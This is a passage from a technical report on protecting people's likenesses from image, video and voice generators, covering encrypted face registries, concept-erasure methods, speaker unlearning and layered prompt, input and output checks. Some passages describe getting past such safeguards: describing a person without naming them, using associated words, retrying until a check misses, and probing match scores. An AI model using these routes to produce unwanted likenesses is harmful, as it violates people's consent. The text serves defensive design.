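A registry can do the comparison without seeing the faces. The usual tool is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and get the correct answer, still encrypted. Nobody has built a likeness registry this way, but the parts exist. One design would work as follows:

1. The teacher's phone computes an embedding from her selfie and encrypts it with a public key. The registry receives only the encrypted embedding.
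2. A separate organization holds the secret key that can decrypt results. It never receives the list of embeddings.
3. When a pupil uploads a photo to an AI company, the company computes an embedding of each face, encrypts it with the same public key and sends it to the registry.
4. The registry multiplies and adds the encrypted numbers to compute a similarity score for every registered person. It can't read any of the scores.
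5. The key holder decrypts the scores, compares them with the match threshold and tells the AI company only "match" or "no match".

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the teacher's stored embedding be (0.6, 0.8) and the uploaded face be (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.96$$

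A stranger with the embedding (0.8, −0.6) scores $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. The registry does these steps on encrypted numbers, so it learns neither the faces nor the scores.

Encryption makes the comparison slower and the files larger. *Secure Face Matching Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Boddeti, 2018) encrypted embeddings of 512 numbers into templates of 16 kilobytes and compared a pair in about 0.01 seconds, with little loss of accuracy. For 10,000 registered people, the templates would fill 160 megabytes, but each uploaded face would take 100 seconds to check. Checking ten million faces a day would require more than 11,000 machines running constantly.

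Later work greatly reduced this computation. *HERS* (Engelsma, Jain and Boddeti, 2020) compressed the embeddings, packed many people's numbers into each encrypted block, and searched 100 million entries in about 500 seconds. If the time fell in proportion to the size of the list, checking one face against 10,000 people would take 0.05 seconds, and about six machines could handle ten million faces a day. This estimate is optimistic because packing saves less time on short lists, but a large AI company could afford even ten times as many machines.

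Private set intersection, a related family of methods, lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. It suits email addresses and phone numbers better than faces because the usual versions look for exact matches.

Encryption doesn't make the face matcher more accurate, and people must still trust the registry and the key holder, who could decrypt every face if they worked together. A hacker who broke into both could do the same. The key holder should therefore be independent of the registry, perhaps a regulator. It should also limit how many queries each company can send and never release exact match scores, because someone who can see how a score changes can adjust an artificial face step by step until it resembles a registered person's.

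Refusals can also reveal who has registered. A pupil who uploads a teacher's photo and gets a refusal can guess that the teacher has registered, however well the registry protects her template. The AI company could hide this by giving the same unexplained refusal for every kind of blocked request, but honest users would then not know why their requests were refused.

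## Erasing a person from a model's weights

A company that has verified the actor's request could try to remove her from the model itself. The obvious way is to delete her photos from the training data and retrain, but retraining Stable Diffusion takes more than 150,000 hours on an A100, a data-center graphics processor, according to *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Filtering the data also doesn't guarantee that the model will stop producing what was removed. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on data filtered for explicit images, yet the images it generated from a standard set of prompts still contained 586 exposed body parts, compared with 743 for version 1.4.

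Researchers therefore developed concept erasure, which edits a trained model so that it no longer produces a chosen person, style or object. The edit has two competing aims. The actor's name should stop producing her face, and the model should still depict everyone else correctly. Researchers check the second aim on retained identities, the people the model should still depict. In published tests, erasure has worked well for up to 100 celebrities in an image model from 2022.

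### How a name becomes a face

Most of these tests use Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its text encoder splits the prompt into words or parts of words and turns each into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. The encoder passes information from earlier words to later ones, so in "Bill Clinton walking" the embedding of "walking" contains some information about Clinton. Lu and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt. The model still drew a puppy.

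The embeddings reach the picture through cross-attention layers. These layers multiply the embedding $e_i$ of each word by two matrices of learned weights, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to get a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Each patch of the unfinished picture has a query $q$, and it receives a weighted sum of the values:

$$\sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

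Here $d$ is the length of the keys. The key determines how much a patch attends to a word, and the value determines what the word contributes. A patch where a face is forming attends strongly to "Clinton" and receives values that push it toward his features. An editor can break this link between name and face in the text encoder, in $W_K$ and $W_V$, or in the rest of the denoising network.

In the early steps of generating an image, the model forms a vague face that could be anyone's, and the person becomes recognizable only in later steps. An edit that changes the early steps to erase Paul Walker can therefore also damage pictures of Paul Wesley.

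### The methods of 2023 and 2024

Three methods from these years set the terms for the field, and newer papers now use them mainly as baselines. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion, 2023) briefly retrains part of the model on the name it should forget. Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, write the general objective of such methods as

$$\min_{\theta'} \; \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, c_a) \rVert^2 + \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, c_p) - \epsilon_{\theta}(z_t, c_p) \rVert^2$$

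Here $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c)$ is the noise that the original model predicts in an unfinished picture $z_t$ when the prompt is $c$, and $\epsilon_{\theta'}$ is the edited model's prediction. The left-hand term trains the edited model to treat the actor's name $c_e$ like a neutral phrase $c_a$, such as "a person". The right-hand term keeps its predictions unchanged for prompts $c_p$ that the edit should not affect.

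ESD goes further than training the model to treat the name like a neutral phrase. It measures how far the name shifts the model's prediction from the one it makes with no prompt, then trains the model to shift its prediction in the opposite direction. If the prediction at one point is 2 without a prompt and 5 with the actor's name, the edited model might learn to predict −1 when given the name. This can push the model so far that it stops drawing a person at all.

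Training on a bare name also leaves it unclear what the model should forget. Pham and colleagues point out that pictures of Barack Obama often include a business suit and an American flag, so the edit may weaken those too. They add the same context to the name and its replacement, so that the model learns to turn "Henry Cavill waving" into a neutral person waving. In a test that erased five kinds of object, adding this to ESD raised the share of other objects the model still drew correctly from 47% to 73%.

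UCE (Unified Concept Editing, 2024) skips the training. It changes only the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, and chooses the new matrix $W'$ to minimize

$$\sum_{e} \lVert W' e - W a \rVert^2 + \sum_{p} \lVert W' p - W p \rVert^2$$

where each $e$ is the embedding of an erased name, $a$ is the embedding of its neutral replacement, and each $p$ is an embedding to preserve. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the answer in one calculation, which takes about two seconds.

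A toy example shows how the edit can still affect people it wasn't meant to change. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and $W = (1, 1)$ produced a single output. Bill Clinton's embedding is (1, 0), which gives 1, and the editor wants 0. Bill Murray's is (0.8, 0.6), which gives 1.4, and the editor wants to keep it. The only matrix that does both is $W' = (0, 2.33)$. A third celebrity with the embedding (0, 1), whom the editor didn't list, now produces 2.33 instead of 1. Real embeddings have far more dimensions, but each added name uses some of them up.

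MACE (2024) was designed to erase many people at once. It works in four steps:

1. A closed-form edit stops other words from carrying the name. In "Bill Clinton walking", the word "walking" gets the key and value it would have had if the prompt had named a generic person.
2. For each person, the original model generates eight portraits, and segmentation software marks where the person appears. A small add-on module then trains for 50 updates to reduce the attention that those areas pay to the name.
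3. This training concentrates on the later part of the denoising, after the vague face has formed, which protects other people called Bill.
4. A second closed-form calculation merges all the modules into one set of weights that reproduces each module's effect on its own person's name.

### Measuring whether someone is gone

Lu and colleagues also built the benchmark that several later papers adopted. They chose 200 celebrities whom Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws accurately enough that the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a free program that recognizes famous faces, identified more than 99% of the portraits. They assigned 100 to be erased and the other 100 to be kept.

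The benchmark reports two accuracies. $Acc_e$ is the share of images of erased people in which the detector's top guess is still the person named in the prompt, so lower is better. $Acc_s$ is the same share for retained people, so higher is better. The harmonic mean combines them:

$$H_c = \frac{2}{(1 - Acc_e)^{-1} + (Acc_s)^{-1}}$$

After MACE erased all 100 people, the detector still recognized 4.31% of the images of erased people and 84.56% of those of retained people. The overall score is

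$$H_c = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{0.9569} + \frac{1}{0.8456}} = \frac{2}{1.045 + 1.183} \approx 0.898$$

or 89.8%. The harmonic mean punishes a method that does only half the job. For the unedited model, $Acc_e$ is 96.48% and $Acc_s$ is 93.88%. An ordinary average of 3.52 and 93.88 would give that model nearly 49%, although it has erased nobody, while the harmonic mean gives it 6.8%.

The detector recognizes only celebrities, so the benchmark can't include the teacher. The benchmark also counts an erasure as successful whenever the detector's top prediction is someone else, even if the actor's friends would recognize her in the picture.

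Another weakness is that an image with no face counts as a success. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. After ESD erased one, five or ten celebrities, only 66% to 74% of the images made with their names contained a detectable face. UCE kept that share above 98%. Suppose a method makes 250 images, 165 of them contain a face, and the detector recognizes the erased person in 10. The benchmark reports 4%, but the share among images with faces is 6%. The missing faces matter more to users than to the actor, since a user who asks for a portrait may get a landscape. A paper that leaves out the share of images with faces can therefore make a method look more precise than it is.

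Lu and colleagues tested MACE by erasing 1, 5, 10 and 100 people, and acknowledged that its overall score fell noticeably between 10 and 100. UCE deteriorated faster, and once it had erased more than ten people, the model quickly lost the ability to depict those it was meant to keep. In the 100-person test, the researchers also removed parts of MACE to see what each contributed.

| Version | Erased people still recognized | Retained people recognized | Overall score |
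|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 96.48% | 93.88% | 6.79% |
| Closed-form edit only | 67.79% | 85.05% | 46.72% |
| With one module per person, averaged together | 0.08% | 32.16% | 48.66% |
| With modules merged by formula | 18.70% | 61.78% | 70.21% |
| Full method, trained on later steps | 4.31% | 84.56% | 89.78% |

The interference between edits is clearest in the third row, where a simple average of 100 modules erased almost everyone it should have, but also about two-thirds of the people it should have kept.

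### Editing the text encoder

Later methods edit parts of the model closer to the prompt, or make the edit depend on what the prompt asks for. TEA (Text Encoder Alignment) changes only the text encoder, not the image-generating network. It starts with paired prompts written by a language model, which produces 10 prompts that name the person and, for each of those, five that describe the same scene without them.

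TEA then trains two networks against each other. A small classifier, the discriminator, tries to tell from the embeddings whether a prompt named the person. The encoder learns to make the two kinds of prompt indistinguishable, while a penalty keeps its embeddings of the neutral prompts close to the originals. Farashah and colleagues justify this with a bound:

$$R_c \le R_n + \tfrac{1}{2} d_H$$

$R_c$ is the chance that a prompt naming the person produces them, $R_n$ is the same chance for neutral prompts, and $d_H$ measures how well the best available classifier can separate the two sets of prompt embeddings. If no classifier can separate them, the image network can't either, because it receives only the embeddings. The bound applies only to the kinds of prompt in the two sets, so it doesn't cover descriptions nobody thought to include.

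The detector recognized fewer than 1% of the images of erased celebrities, whether one, five or ten had been erased. At least 96.8% of the images still contained a face, so TEA was replacing people instead of deleting them. Accuracy on 100 retained people was 89.7% after one erasure and 82.6% after ten, compared with 89.8% for the unedited model. GLoCE, a 2025 method that adds a module for each erased person and switches it on only when that person seems to be present, protected retained people better. But 5.2% of the images of erased people were still recognizable after either five or ten erasures, and generation was about 20% slower.

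TEA trains in about five seconds, compared with 0.7 hours for ESD. It isn't clearly better than MACE at preserving the model's ability to depict other people. TEA lost about 7 percentage points of retained accuracy after ten erasures, while MACE lost about 9 after a hundred. These figures are only roughly comparable because the two papers started from different baseline accuracies, and Farashah and colleagues left MACE out of their celebrity comparison. Still, they suggest that TEA's speed alone won't make it practical to erase long lists of people.

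### Removing single features

Sparse autoencoders allow more precise erasure. These networks rewrite an embedding as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) puts one inside the text encoder. To erase Bill Clinton, the method finds the features that his name activates most strongly, excludes any that a retained name also activates, and scales down the rest. This leaves the features he shares with other people unchanged.

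Passing an embedding through the autoencoder always distorts it slightly, which could harm the results of ordinary prompts. Tian and colleagues found that the size of the distortion differed clearly between erased names and everything else. They used this difference to detect erased names, so prompts without one skip the autoencoder.

They erased 50 celebrities and compared their method with earlier ones.

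| Method | Erased people still recognized | Retained people recognized |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 7.30% | 10.39% |
| MACE | 3.29% | 84.64% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.00% | 89.12% |

The 89.12% equals the unedited model's accuracy, as one would expect if retained names skip the edit. But Tian and colleagues trained the autoencoder on the names of all 200 celebrities in the benchmark, including the retained ones. A name it wasn't trained on, such as that of someone who becomes famous next year, would be a harder test. Tian and colleagues also tested the method on 10,000 captions written by real users and not used in training, and it changed those images much less than MACE did.

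An autoencoder in the text encoder works more like a filter than an edit to what the model learned, so the model's weights still contain the actor's face. The company can switch her features on or off whenever she grants or withdraws permission, whereas reversing a merged edit like MACE's means rebuilding the weights from the original. But the protection depends on whoever runs the model keeping the filter in place, which matters for downloadable copies. Even when an edit changes the weights, someone who has them can sometimes recover an erased identity.

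### Damage to other people

A person the model is meant to keep can remain recognizable while every picture of them changes. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) measures this change with FID, a statistical distance between two sets of images that is 0 when the sets have the same statistics. The paper also introduces CARE, a method that edits the cross-attention values while the model generates an image and leaves the weights unchanged.

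Upman and colleagues blame the damage on what faces have in common. The values for "Bruce Lee" contain both what is distinctive about him and what makes any face a face, so subtracting all of it harms other people. CARE records the values for a few retained names, stacks them as the $M$ rows of a matrix $B$, and replaces the original direction $t$ with

$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{M} B^\top B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

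Suppose $t = (1, 1)$, where the first number represents what is distinctive about Bruce Lee and the second represents what all faces share. Suppose also that the retained people's first numbers are all 0, their second numbers have an average square of 4, and $\gamma = 0.2$. The new direction is then $(1/0.2,\ 1/4.2)$, or about (5, 0.24), so CARE now subtracts mostly what is distinctive about him.

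With Bruce Lee erased, the FID for pictures of Tom Cruise was 71.2 under MACE, 13.1 under AdaVD (an earlier method that subtracts the whole direction) and 5.9 under CARE. But with Melania Trump erased, pictures of Anne Hathaway changed slightly more under CARE than under AdaVD. The result also depends on the setting $\gamma$. At 0.10, pictures of Bruce Lee matched his name about as well as before the edit, so the method had preserved his likeness along with everyone else's. At 0.20, the erasure worked. A company would need to check for such failures for each person it erases, because the FID for everyone else can be low whether or not the erasure worked.

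Pictures of two people are a stricter test, since the model has to erase one and keep the other. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Farashah and colleagues, 2026) requested images of an erased celebrity together with a retained one and measured how often the detector recognized the retained person. The paper's method, NLCE, weakens the erased person's name in the prompt, strengthens related concepts, and then removes any remaining traces from the part of the picture where that person would appear.

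| Method | Retained person recognized, Anna Kendrick erased | Elon Musk erased | Bill Clinton erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (version that edits the wider network) | 22.67% | 39.33% | 14.67% |
| UCE | 58.00% | 56.67% | 58.67% |
| MACE | 78.00% | 70.67% | 65.33% |
| GLoCE | 94.67% | 95.33% | 95.33% |
| NLCE | 94.00% | 93.33% | 96.67% |

GLoCE and NLCE both edit only the part of the image where the person appears, and this seems to matter more than how they make the edit. This also benefits the actor's colleagues, who have made no request, because honoring hers with the older methods would often have spoiled a group picture of the cast.

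Edits that erase faces can also damage unrelated concepts, and vice versa. When Tian and colleagues used MACE to erase 100 artists' styles, recognition of 100 celebrities who were not targets of the edit fell from 89% to 11%. A company that used the same tool to honor requests from artists and actors would have to test how erasing each group affects the other.

### Video

In video, erasure also has to handle a person who moves. *EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted sparse autoencoders to two open video models, CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo. The autoencoder has one branch for the scene and another for the people to erase, with a separate group of features for each person. At each denoising step, the system uses these features to find where in the frames the person is forming and steers only that area away from depicting them. The video model's weights don't change.

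They tested five public figures: Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Queen Elizabeth and Taylor Swift. After erasure, the detector still identified the person in 8.0% of cases on CogVideoX-5B and 19.2% on HunyuanVideo. When they erased one figure and generated the other four, the detector identified those four in 58.6% and 61.5% of cases, respectively, rates roughly equal to or higher than those of the better competing methods.

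These results are weaker than the ones for still images. On HunyuanVideo, about one attempt in five still produced a recognizable person, and each frame took nearly twice as long to generate. The five people tested are also among the most photographed in the world. An actor who appears less often in the training data may be easier to erase, but a test on five people can't establish that.

### From a hundred people to ten thousand

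Recent papers haven't tested erasing many more people than MACE did. *SPEED* (2025) includes tests with 10, 50 and 100 celebrities. Tian and colleagues stopped at 50, and TEA at ten. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) also uses ten in its test of several people at once, and replaces all of them with the same word, "celebrity". Some other paper may have gone further, but the benchmark's list has only 100 people to erase, which discourages larger tests.

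Computing time isn't the main obstacle. In timings that Upman and colleagues compiled for ten concepts, MACE took 535 seconds of preparation and training, or about 54 seconds per concept. At that rate, erasing ten thousand people would take one graphics processor about six days. SPM, a 2024 method that also trains a module for each concept, took about two hours per concept, or more than two years for ten thousand people. These figures are rough, since Shi and colleagues measured about a tenth of that time for SPM on different hardware. CARE needed 1.2 seconds of preparation for ten concepts.

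Quality is the harder limit. Ten thousand people is a hundred times as many as in the largest of these tests, and Lu and colleagues warned that the decline between 10 and 100 erasures could prevent their method from scaling to thousands. Interference can be severe when the concepts are similar. When Shi and colleagues erased ten dog breeds at once, the model edited with MACE drew the remaining breeds correctly only 1.5% of the time. The model edited with NLCE drew them correctly 91.9% of the time, but the erased breeds were still recognizable in 26.8% of images. Faces may be easier or harder to separate than dog breeds, but a list of ten thousand people would include many similar names.

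Averages also hide the people for whom erasure failed. MACE's 4.31% could mean that every erased celebrity appears in about one image out of 23, or that about four of the 100 appear every time and the rest never do. The difference may not matter to a researcher comparing methods, but it would to an actor who asked for her face to be erased. *SPEED*'s protocol generates 500 images of erased people in total, so with 100 people erased, each gets only five, too few to show that any one person's request worked.

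The evidence is also limited because Lu, Farashah, Tian, Upman, Shi and their colleagues all ran their celebrity tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Newer image models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 use several text encoders and process words and image patches together, so methods that edit $W_K$ and $W_V$ in separate cross-attention layers don't carry over directly. Farashah and colleagues applied TEA to Stable Diffusion 3.5 to erase nudity and artists' styles, but not people.

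An edit might not have to be repeated for every model, because different models often use the same published text encoders. Farashah and colleagues edited two of Stable Diffusion 3.5's encoders to suppress nudity, then put the edited encoders into another company's model, FLUX.1-dev, without further training. The share of hostile prompts that produced images flagged as nude fell from 66% to 25%, and some of the remaining flags were false alarms on clothed people. If the same worked for identities, a single edit could cover several models. None of these studies tested this on a person, and it wouldn't help with a company that builds its own encoder.

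### Erasing a voice

Some speech models have a fixed list of voices, and the developer can delete an entry from it. Newer models can copy a voice from a recording of a few seconds, even if the speaker never appeared in the training data. Because the user supplies the recording and the model doesn't need a name, it could still copy the voice after the developer erased the link between the two.

Speaker unlearning attacks this problem by training the model to ignore one person's recordings as a guide to how it should sound. A developer might proceed as follows:

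1. Collect recordings of the protected speaker.
2. Have the original model read many texts aloud without any reference recording, so that it uses arbitrary voices.
3. Train the edited model to produce that kind of speech whenever it receives one of the protected speaker's recordings.
4. Train it at the same time on other speakers' recordings, with the original model's output as the target, so that it still copies them accurately.

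Given a recording of the person who opted out, the edited model reads the user's text clearly but in someone else's voice. It has to do this even with recordings that weren't in its training data, such as a phone call or an interview in a noisy room, without changing the voices of people who sound similar. In effect, the weights now contain a speaker recognition system, with the usual trade-off between missed matches and false ones but no threshold that anyone can adjust afterwards.

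This method can help people who aren't famous. The teacher could record herself for a few minutes, and a model trained on that recording might refuse to copy her from a classroom video. But she would have to give the recording to every company that makes such a model, and each company would have to retrain its model for each new request or batch of requests. The celebrity benchmark for images doesn't measure how well this works, because the two tasks fail in different ways.

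### A face that comes from a photo

After the actor is erased from a model, it depicts a stranger when a user types her name. Lu and colleagues suggest that companies edit a model before releasing it, which would also reduce casual misuse by people who run their own copies. Like a block on her name, the edit has to cover other spellings of the name and her best-known roles.

Erasure doesn't help the teacher, because the weights hold no link between her name and her face for ESD, MACE or TEA to remove, and the pupil's upload supplies her face anyway. Erasure may not protect the actor from uploaded photos either. The celebrity erasure experiments tested written prompts, not photos, so a low $Acc_e$ doesn't show that a model would fail to reproduce an erased person from a reference image.

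A developer could try to extend speaker unlearning to faces by training an image model to draw someone else whenever it receives a photo of the teacher. That would require photos and a new round of training for each person, and it would be hard to undo if someone changed their mind. A company that runs its own model can get the same effect more simply by checking uploaded faces against a list of people who have asked not to be depicted.

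Another possibility is to alter the photos instead of the model. Lu and colleagues describe cloaking, which changes a picture in ways that people hardly notice but that disrupt a model's training on it. The school could cloak the teacher's portrait before posting it. Lu and colleagues point out that this works only for pictures that aren't online yet. It also doesn't protect the photo that the pupil takes of her himself.

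## Blocking a likeness when content is generated

A company that runs an image model on its own servers can honor a request without editing the weights. It can check what each user types, what they upload and what the model produces, and block the image at any of those points. OpenAI already does this for sexual, violent and other prohibited pictures, so an opt-out list could use the same checks.

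### One request through ChatGPT

Suppose the pupil uploads the teacher's staff portrait to ChatGPT and asks for a picture of her asleep at her desk. The system cards that OpenAI published for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and for Images 2.5 that September describe four steps:

1. Prompt check: software reads the request before the image model receives it, and refuses it if it breaks a policy.
2. Input check: a safety model that understands both text and pictures examines everything that ChatGPT passes to the image generator, including the portrait. Since Images 2.5, OpenAI has also analyzed the prompt and the uploaded picture together, because a harmless photo and a harmless sentence can combine into a malicious edit.
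3. Generation: the image model makes the picture.
4. Output check: the safety model examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

The picture of the sleeping teacher might pass every check. It isn't sexual or violent, and although OpenAI's rules require her consent, nothing in the portrait reveals whether she gave it. An opt-out list would supply that information. A company could add one to the existing steps like this:

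| Step | What the company would store | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt check | Names, other spellings, stage names, best-known roles | Requests that name the actor | Descriptions of the actor, and nearly all requests for the teacher |
| Input check | Face embeddings and voiceprints | Uploaded photos and recordings of either woman | Photos and recordings too poor to match |
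| Output check | The same embeddings and voiceprints | Faces and voices that the model produced from a description or an unmatched upload | Many drawings and partial likenesses |

A voiceprint is the equivalent of a face embedding for recordings of speech.

The prompt check uses the least computing power because it runs before the model generates anything. The output check wastes a whole generation each time it refuses, but it works however the user got the model to produce the face. The teacher needs both face checks because software that fails to match a portrait in which she is half turned away may still recognize her when the model draws her from the front.

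Finding the teacher's face in a photo isn't enough reason to refuse an edit. A colleague might upload a staff photo of twenty people and ask ChatGPT to remove a trash can from the background. Refusing would protect nobody, since the teacher objected to being redrawn in new scenes. A joint check of prompt and picture, like the one in Images 2.5, could distinguish these two kinds of edit if the company trained it to detect whether an edit changes a listed person.

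### The cost of adding one person

To add the teacher, the company computes an embedding from her enrollment photo and stores it. An embedding of 512 numbers takes up about 2 kilobytes, so ten thousand people need about 20 megabytes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), people make more than 3 billion images a week with its models, or about 5,000 a second. If each image contained one face, comparing every face with the whole list would take

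$$5{,}000 \times 10{,}000 \times 512 \approx 26 \text{ billion}$$

multiplications a second, which is a small fraction of what one data-center graphics processor can do. Finding the faces and computing their embeddings takes much more work, but the company does that once per picture however long the list is.

Erasing the same people with MACE would take days, and the company would have to redo the work for its next model. With a list, it can add or remove someone in seconds and use the same entry for every model it runs. In practice, false matches limit how long the list can be.

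### What OpenAI measured

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce pictures that break its policies and measured each safeguard separately. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI counted a picture as violating if the consensus was that it broke a policy. Of the 3,112 pictures, 685 were violating. The image check caught 598 of these (87.3%), the prompt check caught 529 (77.2%), and at least one of the two caught 658 (96.1%).

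| | Prompt check caught it | Prompt check missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Image check caught it | 469 | 129 |
| Image check missed it | 60 | 27 |

If the two checks failed independently, they would together have caught

$$1 - (1 - 0.873)(1 - 0.772) \approx 0.971$$

or 97.1%, and would have missed about 20 pictures instead of 27. Their misses therefore overlap slightly. An opt-out list would probably have the same weakness, since a user who describes the actor without naming her and asks for a cartoon could get past both the name check and the face check.

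ChatGPT also has a thinking mode, in which it reasons about the request and can search the web before generating an image. OpenAI reran the same prompts in this mode until it had enough violating images to measure.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
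| Caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Expected if the checks were independent | 97.1% | 88.0% |
| Missed by both, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The checks look much worse in thinking mode, but users would have seen violating pictures about equally often. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe picture, so it makes fewer violating pictures. Those that remain may be harder to spot. This training wouldn't necessarily help the teacher, because a picture of her asleep at her desk already looks safe.

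In September, OpenAI tested the two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0. It reported how often hostile prompts led to users seeing a violating picture.

| Violating picture shown | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual content | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| "Other", including compromising depictions of real people | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

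None of the differences between the new models and Images 2.0 is statistically significant. The percentages in the last row would fit a set of 914 prompts, in which case Images 2.0 produced 19 violating pictures and the new models produced 15 and 14. The "Other" category also mixes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people with religious satire, attempts to bypass the safeguards and other requests, so OpenAI's figure doesn't separately measure how well the checks protect real people. Readers also can't compare the two system cards directly. Images 2.0 showed violating pictures for 0.9% of attempts in April but 1.64% in September, so OpenAI had probably changed the prompts or the grading.

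Neither test measures how often people on OpenAI's opt-out list still appear. A system could do well on both and still produce flattering portraits of every listed actor, because those portraits would break no rule other than the actors' requests not to be depicted.

Even if the same detection rates applied to likenesses, they would protect one person less well than they seem to. Someone who wants a single picture of the teacher can keep trying. If each attempt produced her face and the checks missed 3.9% of those pictures independently, the chance that at least one of twenty attempts got through would be

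$$1 - 0.961^{20} \approx 55\%$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and a pupil who tries small variations may succeed more or less often than this. The company can reduce the risk by limiting an account after several refusals for the same listed face.

Stricter checks also block more legitimate requests. When OpenAI tested its GPT-4o image generator in 2025, letting the chat model refuse requests as well raised the share of hostile attempts handled safely from 95.5% to 97.1%, but lowered the share of permitted requests that went through from 94.1% to 85.6%. OpenAI didn't publish an equivalent figure for permitted requests in the system cards for Images 2.0 or 2.5.

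OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that Sora 2's safeguards blocked 98.4% of sexual videos that used a person's likeness and let through 97.6% of harmless ones. This was a demanding test of the sexual-content filters because OpenAI used thousands of hostile prompts and a version of the model that didn't refuse anything. It didn't measure the separate rule that blocked depictions of real people who hadn't consented, which failed for Bryan Cranston.

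### A description in place of a name

OpenAI once measured how often its system drew real people. In 2023 it tried to block images of all public figures, using safeguards described in its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). ChatGPT could refuse a request or rewrite the prompt to remove names, a blocklist covered specific names, and a classifier checked finished pictures for public figures.

Removing a person's name from a prompt didn't always stop the model from depicting them. In OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT rewrote "Lebron James as a jockey" as "A professional basketball player as a jockey". An early version of the image model sometimes drew public figures from such rewritten prompts, and even from a request for "a famous pop-star". Testers outside the company also got images of specific public figures by using words associated with them. A company can't list every role, costume or type of person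 that a model connects with a person's face.

To test the finished system, OpenAI wrote 500 prompts that asked for public figures. Software found the pictures with faces, GPT-4 identified the people, and human reviewers checked its answers. The early version produced public figures in 2.5% of pictures, and the version with all the safeguards produced none. OpenAI then tested 500 prompts from early users that were likely to produce public figures, often without asking for one directly. About 0.7% of these prompts still produced one. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image system refused 29.0%, and the rest produced pictures without a public figure.

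These are good results for their time, but zero in 500 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The test also probably missed people whom neither GPT-4 nor the reviewers recognized, such as a working actor with a few television credits. OpenAI was blocking everyone famous, so it didn't need to know who had objected. When it replaced that block with an opt-out list in 2025, the system had to tell a listed actor from an unlisted one.

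Since no name list can cover every description, a system has to rely mainly on checking the images it generates. Someone who asks for "a famous pop-star" and gets the actor's face hasn't tried to depict her, so refusing the request would be unfair. For a similar problem with sexual images, DALL·E 3 ran the prompt again whenever its classifier flagged a picture, and steered the model away from whatever the classifier had detected. A company could do the same with a listed face, and the user would receive a picture of someone else.

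### How well software matches a generated face

The output check works only if the software recognizes a person whom a model has drawn. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of matching with the names and photos of 1,269 public figures from Wikipedia, ranging from world-famous to obscure. Four open models drew four pictures of each person, and ArcFace, a widely used face recognition program, measured how similar each picture was to the real photo. The models generally drew closer likenesses of more famous people, but results varied widely between models. Two models drew faces of the actress Casey Wilson that scored above 0.37, while the other two drew strangers' faces that scored below 0.07.

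Alper and colleagues also checked the software against human judgment. For 100 of the celebrities, nine people rated how much a generated picture resembled the real photo. The correlation between the ratings and the software's scores, which would be 1 if they agreed perfectly, was 0.56 overall. It varied a good deal between groups:

| Group | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| White | 0.74 |
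| Hispanic or Latino | 0.72 |
| Black | 0.44 |
| Asian | 0.36 |
| Men | 0.65 |
| Women | 0.47 |

Each group contained at most a few dozen people, or about fifty for men and women, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but an output check built on this software would probably make more mistakes for Black and Asian people and for women. It would miss some pictures that their friends would recognize and block others that look nothing like them. A company should measure errors separately for each group before it promises everyone the same protection.

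*FaceKit* (2026), a toolkit for studying faces in rare diseases, includes a test closer to what an opt-out list needs. It checks whether the toolkit's image generator reproduces patients from its training data. The developers generated 4,785 pictures, found a face in 4,746, and used three face recognition programs to compare those with the training patients. Some matches were bound to occur because patients with the same syndrome can look alike, so the developers ran the same comparison on 957 real photos of 661 patients who were not in the training data.

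The generated faces were no more likely to match a training patient than the real photos were. Without the real photos as a reference, the developers couldn't have told copying from ordinary resemblance. They also found that photos of the same patient were closer than photos of different patients in about 98% of comparisons with each program, but no threshold separated the patients without errors. For a company that blocks faces, the equivalent reference would be photos of people who aren't on its list.

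Neither study enrolled people who had asked not to be depicted and measured how often a service still generated their likenesses. Alper and colleagues ran their models without a blocking system, and the patients' faces came from a generator built for medical images. The two studies show that researchers have the tools for such a test, and a company could run it on its own list of people who have made that request.

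#### Drawings and partial likenesses

Face matching works best on pictures that look like photographs. If a user asks for the teacher as a cartoon or from behind, the software may find no face, or one that scores far below the threshold.

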